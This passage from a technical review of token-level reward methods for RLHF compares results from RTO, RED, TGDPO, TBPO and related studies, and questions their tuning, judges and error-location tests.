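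The bound cannot hold as stated. Suppose $\gamma=T$ and the old dataset consists of $T$ comparisons that cover every direction evenly, so that $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is close to zero. An online learner could collect the same $T$ comparisons and then $T$ more. By the paper's lower bound, this learner's error on some problem is at least of order $\sqrt{d^2/(2T)}$, which for large $d$ is far above the theorem's upper bound.

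The mistake is that the proof drops every well-covered direction from a sum over feature directions. With $\gamma=T$, each direction contributes $\log(1+4/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is roughly the average squared difference between the compared responses in that direction. The proof assumes these differences have norm at most 2, so with 100 directions covered evenly, $\lambda$ is at most about 0.04, and each direction still contributes about 4.6. After 10,000 comparisons, a direction absent from the old data would contribute about 10.6 (with $V_{\max}=1$). Old data with good coverage would therefore roughly halve the sum rather than eliminate it.

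Old comparisons can still replace new ones, which helps when the old labels are free. But the hardest problems require at least on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in total, counting both old and new. Easier problems may leave more room for improvement. In a simulation with 500 possible responses and 100 features, HPO started from 500 old comparisons and came closer to the best policy than purely online methods did with the same total number of comparisons.

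## Training experiments on language models

The proofs leave out most of what happens when PPO trains a neural network, so experiments are needed to show whether per-token rewards help in practice. Zhong and colleagues ran the most informative experiments for RTO, because they moved the same rewards to different tokens and trained again.

The experiments started from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and used UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with rated responses. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, a judge model compares each of the trained model's responses with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the trained model's win rate. Arena-Hard works the same way but uses harder prompts and responses from an older GPT-4. The length-controlled and style-controlled scores correct for the judge's bias toward long responses.

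| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.22 | 8.58 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 12.23 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 20.20 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 12.89 | 16.2 |
| RTO, rewards on every token | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 |
| RTO, rewards at sentence ends | 23.77 | 19.17 | 19.0 |
| RTO, rewards on the last token | 21.09 | 13.06 | 13.1 |
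| RS-PPO | 27.52 | 21.69 | 19.2 |

SimPO is related to DPO, but scores a whole response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference policy. RS-PPO is the shaping-only version of RTO.

### Why the gain looks like easier optimisation

The three RTO rows have the same total reward for every response, so they have the same best policy, but the length-controlled score falls from 27.00 to 21.09 when the last token receives all the reward. The total reward seems to be no better than the ordinary one, because this last-token version of RTO scored slightly above PPO on AlpacaEval 2 and below it on Arena-Hard.

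RS-PPO supports the same point. Its total reward for a response is the ordinary reward model's score, so the DPO policy doesn't affect how a finished response is judged. It still did about as well as RTO. If the log-ratio rewards helped because they estimated human preferences better, removing them from the total should have made the results worse.

The placement of rewards may matter because of how PPO estimates each token's advantage. Zhong and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation, which adds up rewards and changes in the value function from that token onward, with weights that shrink by a factor of 0.95 per token. A score that arrives 100 tokens later has a direct weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, and can otherwise affect the estimate only through the value function, which is hard to learn. A log-ratio reward arrives at the token it concerns, so its weight is 1.

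The conclusion is slightly weakened because RS-PPO subtracts the summed log-ratio rewards only at the last token. The subtraction therefore has little effect on early tokens until the value function learns to predict it. In a single pass over the data, PPO may optimize part of the DPO signal as if it were real reward, and the DPO policy's preferences may carry over into the final policy.

The experiments also lack a control. RTO and RS-PPO used a much smaller reward model and value function than the PPO baseline, built from a different model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the learning rates differed too. RS-PPO should be compared with a run that applies the small reward model's score to the last token and uses no DPO signal, but Zhong and colleagues report no such run.

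A second experiment, on Reddit summaries with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, supports the optimisation account more directly. RTO used only the log-ratio rewards, with no separate reward model, and both runs were trained to maximise the same total of these rewards. After one pass, the average total was about 0.4 when every token received its own reward and about −0.2 when the last token received the whole total.

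The comparison with PPO in that experiment is less convincing. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to PPO's 67% of the time, but it also preferred the starting model's to PPO's 59% of the time. PPO had made the model worse, which suggests poor tuning. RTO beat DPO 61% of the time on 100 prompts, which is only about two standard errors above an even split.

### The claim about one eighth of the data

Zhong and colleagues also trained RTO and PPO on fractions of the dataset. They report that RTO matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 performance with about one eighth of the data. This experiment comes closest to measuring sample complexity, but its interpretation depends on which data they reduced.

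| What was cut | Source of RTO's token rewards | What the result would test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the PPO stage | All the comparisons | Responses generated during training |
| Comparisons | One eighth of the comparisons | Labels |
| Both | One eighth of the comparisons | A mixture of the two |

Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies which it was. The appendix states only that preference learning used UltraFeedback's pairs and reinforcement learning used its prompts. The first reading seems the most likely, since the paper mentions no second DPO policy or reward model trained on fewer comparisons. Each run makes one pass and generates one response per prompt, so cutting the prompts to one eighth would cut the generated responses by the same factor.

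On that reading, the result does not show how many labels RTO needs. Zhong and colleagues present it as support for both Theorem 4.2 and Proposition 3.2, but the theorem concerns the number of comparisons, while the proposition concerns the number of scored responses. A test of the theorem would train the DPO policy and the reward models on fewer comparisons while keeping every prompt in the PPO stage. The closest to such a test is the GPT-2 experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which log-ratio rewards did worse than a separate reward model as comparisons became scarce.

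The figure of one eighth may also exaggerate the saving in generated responses, because it compares RTO's early progress with a full PPO run. Zhong and colleagues say that PPO's performance levelled off early. If PPO had already reached its final score with a quarter of the data, RTO would have needed half as much data as PPO for the same performance.

### Better scores from the reward model, mixed verdicts from the judge

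RED sets each token's reward to the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. Li and colleagues tested it with the base models LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks included answering questions from the Nectar dataset and summarising Reddit posts. They report average scores from a reward model and GPT-4's comparisons of the trained models with the starting model. In the table, GPT-4's margin is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won minus the percentage it lost.

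| Task and base model | Reward score: PPO | Reward score: RED | GPT-4 margin: PPO | GPT-4 margin: RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

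RED raised the reward model's score in all six cases. The margin of wins over losses, as judged by GPT-4, rose clearly in three of them and hardly changed in the other three, including both LLaMA3 cases. On questions with LLaMA3, RED won 44.5% of comparisons and lost 31.5%, a margin of 13.0 points, while PPO won 38.0% and lost 25.5%, a margin of 12.5 points. This is what one would expect if per-token rewards help PPO raise the reward model's score, since whether a higher score means better responses depends on whether the reward model is right.

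In a third task, Li and colleagues trained models for both helpfulness and harmlessness on SafeRLHF, using a separate reward model for each. Most combinations improved with RED. But when they added it to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, the helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27 while the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

Li and colleagues tested how accurate the token rewards have to be by adding random noise to each one, with a standard deviation as large as that of the rewards. They then adjusted the last token's reward so that the total stayed the same. RED with these noisy rewards still beat PPO with all the reward on the last token. The noise is less damaging than its size suggests. It sums to zero over the response, so the noise from any token onwards equals minus the noise before that token, which doesn't depend on the token.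 The noise therefore makes the estimates less precise without favouring any particular token.

Errors in per-token rewards may do more harm when they favour particular tokens. Li and colleagues also tested ABC, which divides the final score by attention weights. On questions, it did worse than ordinary PPO according to both the reward model and GPT-4. With LLaMA3, GPT-4 preferred the starting model 52.5% of the time and the ABC-trained model 28.0% of the time. Results on summaries were closer. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't capture the reward model's true credits. ABC can also credit early tokens for what comes after them, whereas RED's rewards are exact shaping, so the result fits the theory. However, the result comes from the developers of a competing method.

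Placing rewards at sentence ends may provide much of the benefit of token-level rewards. In the RTO experiments, moving rewards from the last token to sentence ends gained 5.9 points on Arena-Hard, compared with 7.2 for full token-level placement, and 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 5.9. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument for starting from sentences. They report that S2T-RLHF is more stable and robust than existing methods, but only competitive in preference alignment.

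### Token weights in the DPO loss

TGDPO has no reinforcement learning stage, so its gains can't come from making a value function easier to learn. Zhu and colleagues had each model write five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model, either PairRM or ArmoRM, picked the best and worst for comparison. GPT-4o judged the results. Each cell below gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then on Arena-Hard.

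| Model and source of labels | DPO | TDPO | SimPO | TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, PairRM | 41.7 / 30.4 | 40.7 / 30.2 | 39.8 / 28.7 | 43.9 / 34.3 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 36.2 | 41.3 / 36.7 | 37.0 / 28.1 | 42.5 / 40.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 23.2 | 30.3 / 23.1 | 26.2 / 22.6 | 35.8 / 25.4 |
| Gemma2-2B-it, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 26.4 | 41.5 / 27.0 | 34.8 / 21.1 | 43.0 / 30.7 |

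TGDPO's eight gains over DPO are mostly between 2 and 4 points. DPO did better only on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, in the second setting (46.3% against 45.0%).

TGDPO was also much less sensitive to overtraining. Zhu and colleagues trained the first model in the table until each method's loss stopped falling. DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score dropped to 30.7%, about the same as the starting model's 30.6%, and SimPO's dropped to 4.6%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%. For a developer without the budget to search for the best stopping point, this stability may matter more than a couple of points on a benchmark.

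The reason TGDPO works is less clear. In the first setting, plain DPO scored 34.8% with $\beta=0.1$ and 41.7% with $\beta=0.01$. TGDPO, which used $\beta=0.1$ in its own loss, scored 42.8% with token rewards from the $\beta=0.1$ DPO model and 43.9% with token rewards from the $\beta=0.01$ model. Zhu and colleagues take the similarity of the two TGDPO scores as a sign of robustness. But with rewards from the $\beta=0.01$ model and $\alpha=0.5$, a token whose probability DPO had doubled gets a weight of only 1.003 in a preferred response. It is surprising that weights this close to 1 would raise the score nine points above that of plain DPO with the same $\beta$. A run with shuffled token rewards, like Li and colleagues' test with noise, would show whether it matters which tokens get which rewards.

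Nguyen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with TBPO, which applies the preference label at every position. They then measured the models' general ability on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

| Average of six benchmarks | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point after supervised fine-tuning | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
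| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

The standard errors on the individual benchmarks imply a standard error of about 0.45 points on each average. TBPO's lead of 2.6 points on Llama 3 8B is well outside the sampling error of the test questions, and its lead of 1.3 points on Mistral 7B is less clearly so. This comparison does not account for variation between training runs.

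On Llama 3 8B, removing TBPO's correction for comparing tokens in different contexts lowered the average to 68.37, still above every other method. In a separate run, reversing 10% of the labels lowered it to about 67.5, slightly below TDPO with clean labels. This could mean that copying a label to every position makes label errors more harmful, as Chen and colleagues' argument about noisy labels implies. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't train DPO or TDPO on the reversed labels, so TBPO may be no more sensitive to label errors than they are.

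TBPO takes moderately more computing time than DPO. On the same four GPUs, DPO took 1 hour 52 minutes and TBPO took between 2 hours 38 minutes and 2 hours 52 minutes. TIS-DPO took 5 hours 40 minutes because it first has to train two auxiliary models.

### What happened when other teams repeated the tests

Exact replications are scarce, but researchers who propose a new method usually rerun older ones, and those reruns have shown weaker results than the original papers. TDPO has been rerun the most. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, it scored within about one point of DPO on both benchmarks in all four settings, but they set the scale of its extra divergence term to only 0.01, which made a result close to DPO likely. Zhong and colleagues set the scale to 0.2 and found TDPO 2.7 points above DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and exactly level with it on style-controlled Arena-Hard. Nguyen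 and colleagues found TDPO 0.9 points worse than DPO on one model and 1.7 points better on the other. In the same experiments, TIS-DPO scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher than DPO.

Zhong et al. and Zhu et al. ran nearly the same experiment. Both trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback, with the same learning rate and the same main settings for DPO and SimPO. They used different batch sizes, different sampling temperatures for AlpacaEval 2 and possibly different judges. The table gives raw win rates.

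| Method | AlpacaEval 2: Zhong and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2: Zhu and colleagues | Arena-Hard: Zhong and colleagues | Arena-Hard: Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.6 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| DPO | 12.2 | 9.9 | 13.8 | 10.2 |
| TDPO | 12.0 | 11.0 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| SimPO | 20.2 | 16.4 | 15.2 | 21.4 |

SimPO leads DPO on Arena-Hard by 1.4 points in one set of results and by 11.2 in the other. A stricter judge could explain lower scores overall, but the eightfold change in SimPO's lead is more troubling. Most of the gains reported for per-token methods are smaller than the 9.8-point difference between the two leads.

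### Whether response-level methods are enough

Some researchers think assigning credit to individual tokens is unnecessary. *ReMax* (2023) and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) argue that PPO is a poor fit for RLHF because text generation has deterministic transitions and a single reward at the end. Both recommend variants of REINFORCE that don't use a learned value function. One of these, RLOO, gives every token the response's score minus the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

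Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence here, and they conclude that PPO is better than RLOO. With LLaMA on questions, PPO's reward score was 1.455 and RLOO's was −0.079. But when GPT-4 was the judge, PPO's margin over the starting model was 2.0 points and RLOO's was 5.5, so RLOO, the simpler algorithm, was at least as good. PPO with RED was far ahead of both, at 39.0 points.

Adding RED to RLOO helped less, raising the margin on questions from 5.5 to 16.5 but lowering it on summaries. RED has no effect on standard RLOO because it shifts the total rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, and that shift cancels when RLOO subtracts the average. RED can help only if the algorithm credits each token with the rewards that follow it.

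SimPO is a stronger challenge because it uses neither token rewards nor reinforcement learning. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it came within 1.5 points of RTO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 but was nearly 6 points behind on Arena-Hard. Starting from the same model, Zhu and colleagues found that SimPO beat TGDPO by 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.6 on Arena-Hard when TGDPO took its token rewards from DPO. When TGDPO took them from a SimPO-trained policy, it beat SimPO by 10.5 and 3.9 points. The choice of response-level method thus mattered at least as much as the use of token rewards. The best choice in one setting may not be best in another, since SimPO did worse than DPO in all four settings that started from instruction-tuned models.

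These results can be reconciled if PPO's main weakness is its value function. REINFORCE-style methods remove it, while log-ratio rewards and RED reduce PPO's reliance on it. Per-token rewards should then help PPO more than algorithms without a value function, which roughly matches Li and colleagues' data. A decisive test would compare RS-PPO with RLOO, using the same reward model and the same number of generated responses. Zhong and colleagues compared RTO with PPO and with DPO-style methods, but not with RLOO or ReMax.

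### How far to trust the scores

Models judged almost all of these comparisons and also produced most of the training labels. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback and ranked those in Nectar, although Zhong and colleagues and Li and colleagues describe both as human feedback. Reward models labelled the main datasets for TGDPO and the Llama 3 data for TBPO. When a GPT-4 model is also the judge, a method can do well by matching GPT-4's preferences. The Reddit summaries and SafeRLHF have human labels, but GPT-4 or a reward model still scored the results. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how many *human* comparisons a method needs.

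Nguyen and colleagues compared the verdicts of their two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, on 200 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The judges agreed 90% of the time, but nearly every model beat the reference response on nearly every prompt, so high agreement was almost guaranteed. After correction for chance, agreement was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect. Both judges ranked the two versions of TBPO highest, but one ranked the model without preference training last and the other ranked DPO last.

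Length is a known source of bias, and the papers handle it unevenly. Nguyen and colleagues model the chance that the judge prefers response A to response B on prompt $x$ as

$$\sigma\big(\Delta\theta + \lambda\tanh(\Delta\ell/s) + u_x\big),$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the difference in quality between the two systems, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, $s$ sets its scale and $u_x$ allows for the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the prediction with $\Delta\ell$ set to zero. If two systems are equally good but the longer responses of one win 60% of the time, its length-controlled rate is 50%. RTO and TBPO both kept their leads after such a correction, and TBPO's responses were shorter than its rivals'. Zhu and colleagues report only raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, so longer responses may account for part of TGDPO's gains there.

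Uneven tuning may matter more than either problem. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, changing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised plain DPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 6.9 points, more than TGDPO gained over DPO on that benchmark in any of the four settings that started from instruction-tuned models. Zhong and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both ran their DPO baselines at $\beta=0.1$. The best value depends on the model and the data, so those baselines weren't necessarily weak, but a search over $\beta$ could plausibly have reduced the reported gains over DPO.

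The XPO paper warns that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, and the papers on RTO, TGDPO and TBPO report no repeated training runs. If RTO's results vary by a similar amount, its 7.5-point lead over PPO is probably real, but its 1.5-point lead over SimPO on the same benchmark could be chance.

All of this evidence comes from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, most released in 2023 or 2024, and from benchmarks that compare their responses with those of early GPT-4 versions. Current models would win these comparisons so often that scores would barely differ between training methods. RTO's responses were also capped at 1,024 tokens. Credit assignment gets harder as responses grow, so per-token rewards might help more with the much longer outputs of current reasoning models, but these experiments didn't test that.

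## Direct tests of the learned token rewards

Li and colleagues added heavy random noise to RED's token rewards, and RED still beat ordinary PPO. A better benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a method credits the right tokens. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine the token rewards directly.

Researchers can check whether low rewards fall on errors that someone has planted or labelled, and whether a token's reward predicts how the outcome would change if another token replaced it. They can't check the rewards against a single true set, because comparisons determine only total rewards.

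Checking the effect of a replacement requires rollouts, which are completions that a policy writes from a given point. In the example about Australia, the tester would have the policy finish the response many times after both "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney", then compare the average scores. The result depends only on the policy and the total rewards of finished responses, so shaping can't change it. But the test requires a lot of computation. If completions succeed about half the time, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 200 completions of each version. Checking every token of a 500-token response would take more than 100,000 completions.

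Error labels and rollouts can point to different tokens even when both are right. Suppose a response reads "Australia's largest city and capital is Sydney." A labeller would probably mark "Sydney". But if the policy nearly always writes "Sydney" after that opening, the expected score drops before the word appears, and rollouts would attribute most of the drop to "largest city and". A token reward that estimates advantages well could therefore match human labels poorly.

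### Errors planted in summaries

Rafailov and colleagues planted errors in summaries of Reddit posts and examined the log-ratio rewards of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO. In one post, a job applicant asked for a salary between 38,000 and 45,000 dollars and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. They changed the offer in the summary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. When they coloured each token by its reward, both changes stood out, while the rewards of the other tokens stayed about the same. The false job title stood out even though it came after the false salary, so the first error had not distorted the rewards of all the later tokens.

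The paper shows two other altered summaries, in which the planted errors were "busted knee" and "iPhone". Rafailov and colleagues call their observations qualitative and say they warrant a large-scale study.

The examples also don't show what DPO contributed. A salary of 250,000 contradicts the post, so the reference policy probably gave it a low probability. Suppose DPO had only made the policy more confident, by raising every next-token probability to the power 1.5 and rescaling. A token with a reference probability of 0.1% would then have a log-ratio about 3.1 lower, before multiplying by $\beta$, than a token with a probability of 50% in the same state. The rewards would be lower for surprising words even though the policy had learned nothing about accuracy from the labels. Comparing the log-ratios with the reference policy's probabilities on the same summaries would help to rule this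 out.

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which log-ratio rewards fail. The DPO rewards were large on line breaks in both the preferred and rejected answers, and missed the amounts that mattered, such as "$135" and "$7". The paper's reward model, Q-RM, gave a low score to the incorrect "$135" and a high score to the correct "0.05".

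This example is also hand-picked, this time by the developers of a competing method. A high log-ratio on a line break means that DPO made a break more likely at that point, perhaps because labellers preferred answers set out in steps, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. But a reward that is high on line breaks in both answers doesn't help distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues say that Q-RM explicitly learns the value of each token from comparisons. Their derivation starts from a policy whose token probabilities sum to one. To make training practical, they assume that the best policy is almost deterministic, which lets them drop the normalising term. The remaining loss compares only the average token scores of the two responses, so the labels can't determine how a score is divided among the tokens. If Q-RM locates errors well, that must be due to the network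 and its training. Examples can't establish how often it succeeds.

### Labels for spans and conversation turns

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators read two responses, highlight the passages they like or dislike in each, give a reason for every highlight, and then choose the better response. A researcher could use such data to test learned token rewards directly by training a DPO policy on the final choices alone and checking whether its log-ratio rewards are lower in the passages that annotators disliked. The test would have to allow for imprecise highlight boundaries, because annotators are told to choose the length of a highlight as if they were pointing something out to another person.

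The human labels contain many mistakes. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) includes a manual check of 108 human highlights, of which 49 were correct, 4 were partially correct, 17 had the wrong category, 31 were incorrect and 7 were impossible to decide. Even if every highlight with the wrong category marked a real problem, only about 65% of the highlights would mark one. A perfect token reward would appear to make many errors when tested against labels of this quality. The paper acknowledges that marking spans is more subjective than giving a simple label or score, but argues that the extra detail is worth the noise.

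Larger units are easier to judge. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, studied conversations in which a model tutors, writes documents or gives medical recommendations to a simulated user. As in PRIME, they trained a log-ratio reward on the outcome of each whole conversation, with no human comparisons, then summed the log-ratios within each of the model's turns.

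To test these sums, three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations and resolved their disagreements, giving 64 labels. The learned rewards matched 47 (73%), and a version with normalised rewards matched 48. Random choice would match 16 on average, so the rewards clearly contained some information about which turns helped. With only 64 labels, however, the standard error is about 5 or 6 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58 after reading the conversations, so in this test a strong general model identified the best and worst turns better than a reward trained for the purpose.

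Judging by the random score, there were only about four turns to choose from. Picking the right turn out of four is much easier than picking the wrong word out of several hundred, so the result is weak evidence about single tokens.

### How noisy the rewards of single tokens are

Wang and colleagues added up the rewards within each turn because the token rewards were unstable. In a tutoring conversation, the sum for the first turn ranked highest from training step 20 on. Within that turn, the rewards of ordinary words such as "with" and "please" kept rising and falling between steps.

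The test compared the rankings at each step with the average over the last 70 steps of training. The ranking of turns settled quickly, while the ranking of tokens took much longer. This comparison probably makes tokens look worse than they are, because most may have rewards close to zero, and tiny changes can reorder them without affecting the few that matter. Matching the final average also doesn't show that the rewards are correct, because they can settle on the wrong tokens.

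Adding up rewards helps if the noise differs from token to token. Suppose each of 100 tokens in a turn has a reward of 0.02 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, five times the reward. The total reward for the turn is then 2 and its noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the sum is much more reliable than the reward for any single token.

Zhao and colleagues provide some support for the independence assumption. In their DPO run, the correlation between the noise at neighbouring positions was below 0.05. Se-DPO relies on a link between noise and the reference policy's uncertainty, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.86 overall. The correlation was weaker among tokens with large rewards, so uncertainty is a less reliable guide to noise for the tokens that training emphasises most.

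The top fifth of tokens by reward early in that run overlapped by 56% with the top fifth late in the run, well above the 20% expected by chance. In a separate run of Se-DPO, the tokens with the largest *weights* early in the run and at the end overlapped by only 34%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the line-break problem reflects an early stage of training and not a permanent flaw in log-ratio rewards, because the ranking of tokens grows more similar to the final ranking as training continues. But the correlation has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint, where the final ranking is compared with itself. The learning rate in their main experiments also falls towards zero, which makes late checkpoints resemble one another. To show that the problem goes away, they would need to check whether the final rewards are concentrated on the tokens that matter.

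### Ranking new responses

Researchers have tested log-ratio rewards much more thoroughly on a different task, picking the better of two whole responses. They usually compare these rewards with a separate reward model trained on the same data.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on three preference datasets, using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the training dataset, the two kinds did about equally well, with the separate model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the separate model was ahead in more than 90%. Its advantage there averaged 3 percentage points, with a maximum of 7. The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed only the prompts or only the model that wrote the responses.

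*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* found larger gaps and looked for their cause. The study trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback's chat data or on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. For the chat models, it also used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the six models.

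| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New problems from the same set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

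On another mathematics benchmark, the log-ratio reward fell almost to chance, while the separate model stayed near perfect. Yet after training on chat, the log-ratio reward was 10 points better than the separate model on mathematics and code. The researchers do not explain this reversal. They conclude that log-ratio rewards are more sensitive to changes in wording, but not that they are worse on every kind of new data.

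The result for new chat responses also conflicts with Lin and colleagues' finding of no gap on the training dataset, including when that dataset was UltraFeedback. Tuning could explain some of the difference, because they searched for good settings on UltraFeedback and then used different learning rates and numbers of passes for the two kinds of reward.

### Why wording matters so much

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* isolates the effect of wording in a smaller experiment. It trains both kinds of reward to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both rank the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate model is still right every time, but the log-ratio reward is right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so training made the log-ratio reward prefer the paraphrased disagreements.

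The cause lies in how one training step changes a policy's probabilities. Suppose that in two similar contexts the policy gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, "Sure" 40% and a third word 10%. If training raises "Yes" in one context, the change carries over to the other in proportion to a coefficient. For tokens $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\mathbb{1}[u=v] - p(u) - p(v) + \sum_k p(k)^2,$$

where $p$ is the distribution over next tokens, here the same in both contexts. The coefficient is 0.42 when both tokens are "Yes" and −0.48 when the other is "Sure". Raising one word takes probability away from its synonym, and the more alike the model's internal representations of the two contexts are, the stronger the effect. The rejected response works the other way: lowering "No" can raise "Nope". Enough steps like these can reverse the ranking of paraphrases.

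Words don't compete this way in a separate reward model. If "Yes" and "Sure" lead to similar internal representations, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

For one-token responses, the researchers prove a cleaner version of the claim, with the internal representations fixed and only the last layer trained. Training then changes only the output weights of tokens that appear in the comparisons. The log-ratio rewards of any two unseen tokens shift by the same amount, so they always tie, which counts as 50% accuracy. A separate reward model can rank them correctly if its representations distinguish good tokens from bad ones. The researchers also test whether the gap instead comes from the use of unfinished text or from the reference policy. Training separate reward models on the representations of all intermediate tokens did not create the gap, and removing the reference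 policy from the log-ratio did not close it.

None of these percentages measures how well the rewards locate errors. The standard pipeline puts a reward model's entire score on the last token, so the model can rank every pair correctly without locating any errors. Chen and colleagues also report that an ordinary reward model can rank responses more accurately than Q-RM, even though policies trained with Q-RM do better.

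The sensitivity to wording is still a reason to doubt the token rewards. If preferred responses in the training data often open with "Certainly", DPO can fit many of the labels by raising that word's log-ratio. The total rewards would then rank similar responses well, but for the wrong reason, and PPO would receive an immediate reward for the opening word.

### Checking values with rollouts

Rollouts come closest to measuring what each part of a response contributes, and Manvi and colleagues used them to train and test a value function. In their method, in-context value learning, the value function takes as input the prompt, the unfinished response, and other finished responses to the same prompt with their scores.

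The average score of the extra responses estimates how likely the policy is to succeed from the start. Their text shows which approaches the policy tends to take and how those approaches turn out, so the value function can compare the unfinished response with similar ones whose results it has been given.

This context must not include the response being evaluated. When Manvi and colleagues included that response and its score, the value function reached zero training loss by copying the score. It predicted the same value at every position, so every token had an advantage of zero.

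The experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with 32 solutions to each problem and a program to mark them right or wrong. The prediction loss on new problems fell roughly as $k^{-0.16}$, where $k$ is the number of solutions in the context, so each doubling reduced it by about 10%. Going from one solution to 32 would reduce it by about 43%.

For a more direct test, the researchers truncated each of 16 solutions at nine evenly spaced points. The policy generated eight new completions from each point, and the share of correct ones served as the true value. The table shows the squared error of the predictions.

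| Part of the solution | Ordinary value function | With other solutions in context |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The error fell by more than half in every part. Always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so in the middle of a solution the ordinary value function did worse than that fixed guess. This is direct evidence of the weakness that per-token rewards are meant to compensate for in PPO. Noise from using only eight completions adds at most about 0.03 to the error, so most of the remaining 0.12 comes from the value function itself.

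The researchers trained two more value functions to imitate the in-context one and compared their predictions with its predictions on new data. The correlation was 0.57 when the imitator saw only the problem and the unfinished solution, and 0.70 when it also saw the correct answer, so knowing the answer was not enough to close the gap. These figures measure agreement with the in-context method, not accuracy, but they suggest that much of the useful information is about how the policy behaves rather than which answers are correct.

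The rollout test measured the value of positions that can be thousands of tokens apart in long solutions. A token's advantage, however, is the difference between two neighbouring values. It is accurate if the errors in those values are nearly equal, because they cancel, but unrelated errors can be larger than a token's small effect. The training results give indirect evidence that the differences are useful. When PPO relied entirely on them, the policy solved 29% of problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 11% when the differences came from an ordinary value function. When PPO relied on the final score, as is more usual, the policy solved 17% with either value function.

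In-context value learning needs a group of scored solutions for every problem to reach this accuracy, and the value function needs a context long enough to hold them. A program can score math solutions with little compute. For chat, the scores would have to come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, and rollouts would then show how well the token values predict that model's scores, including the mistaken ones.
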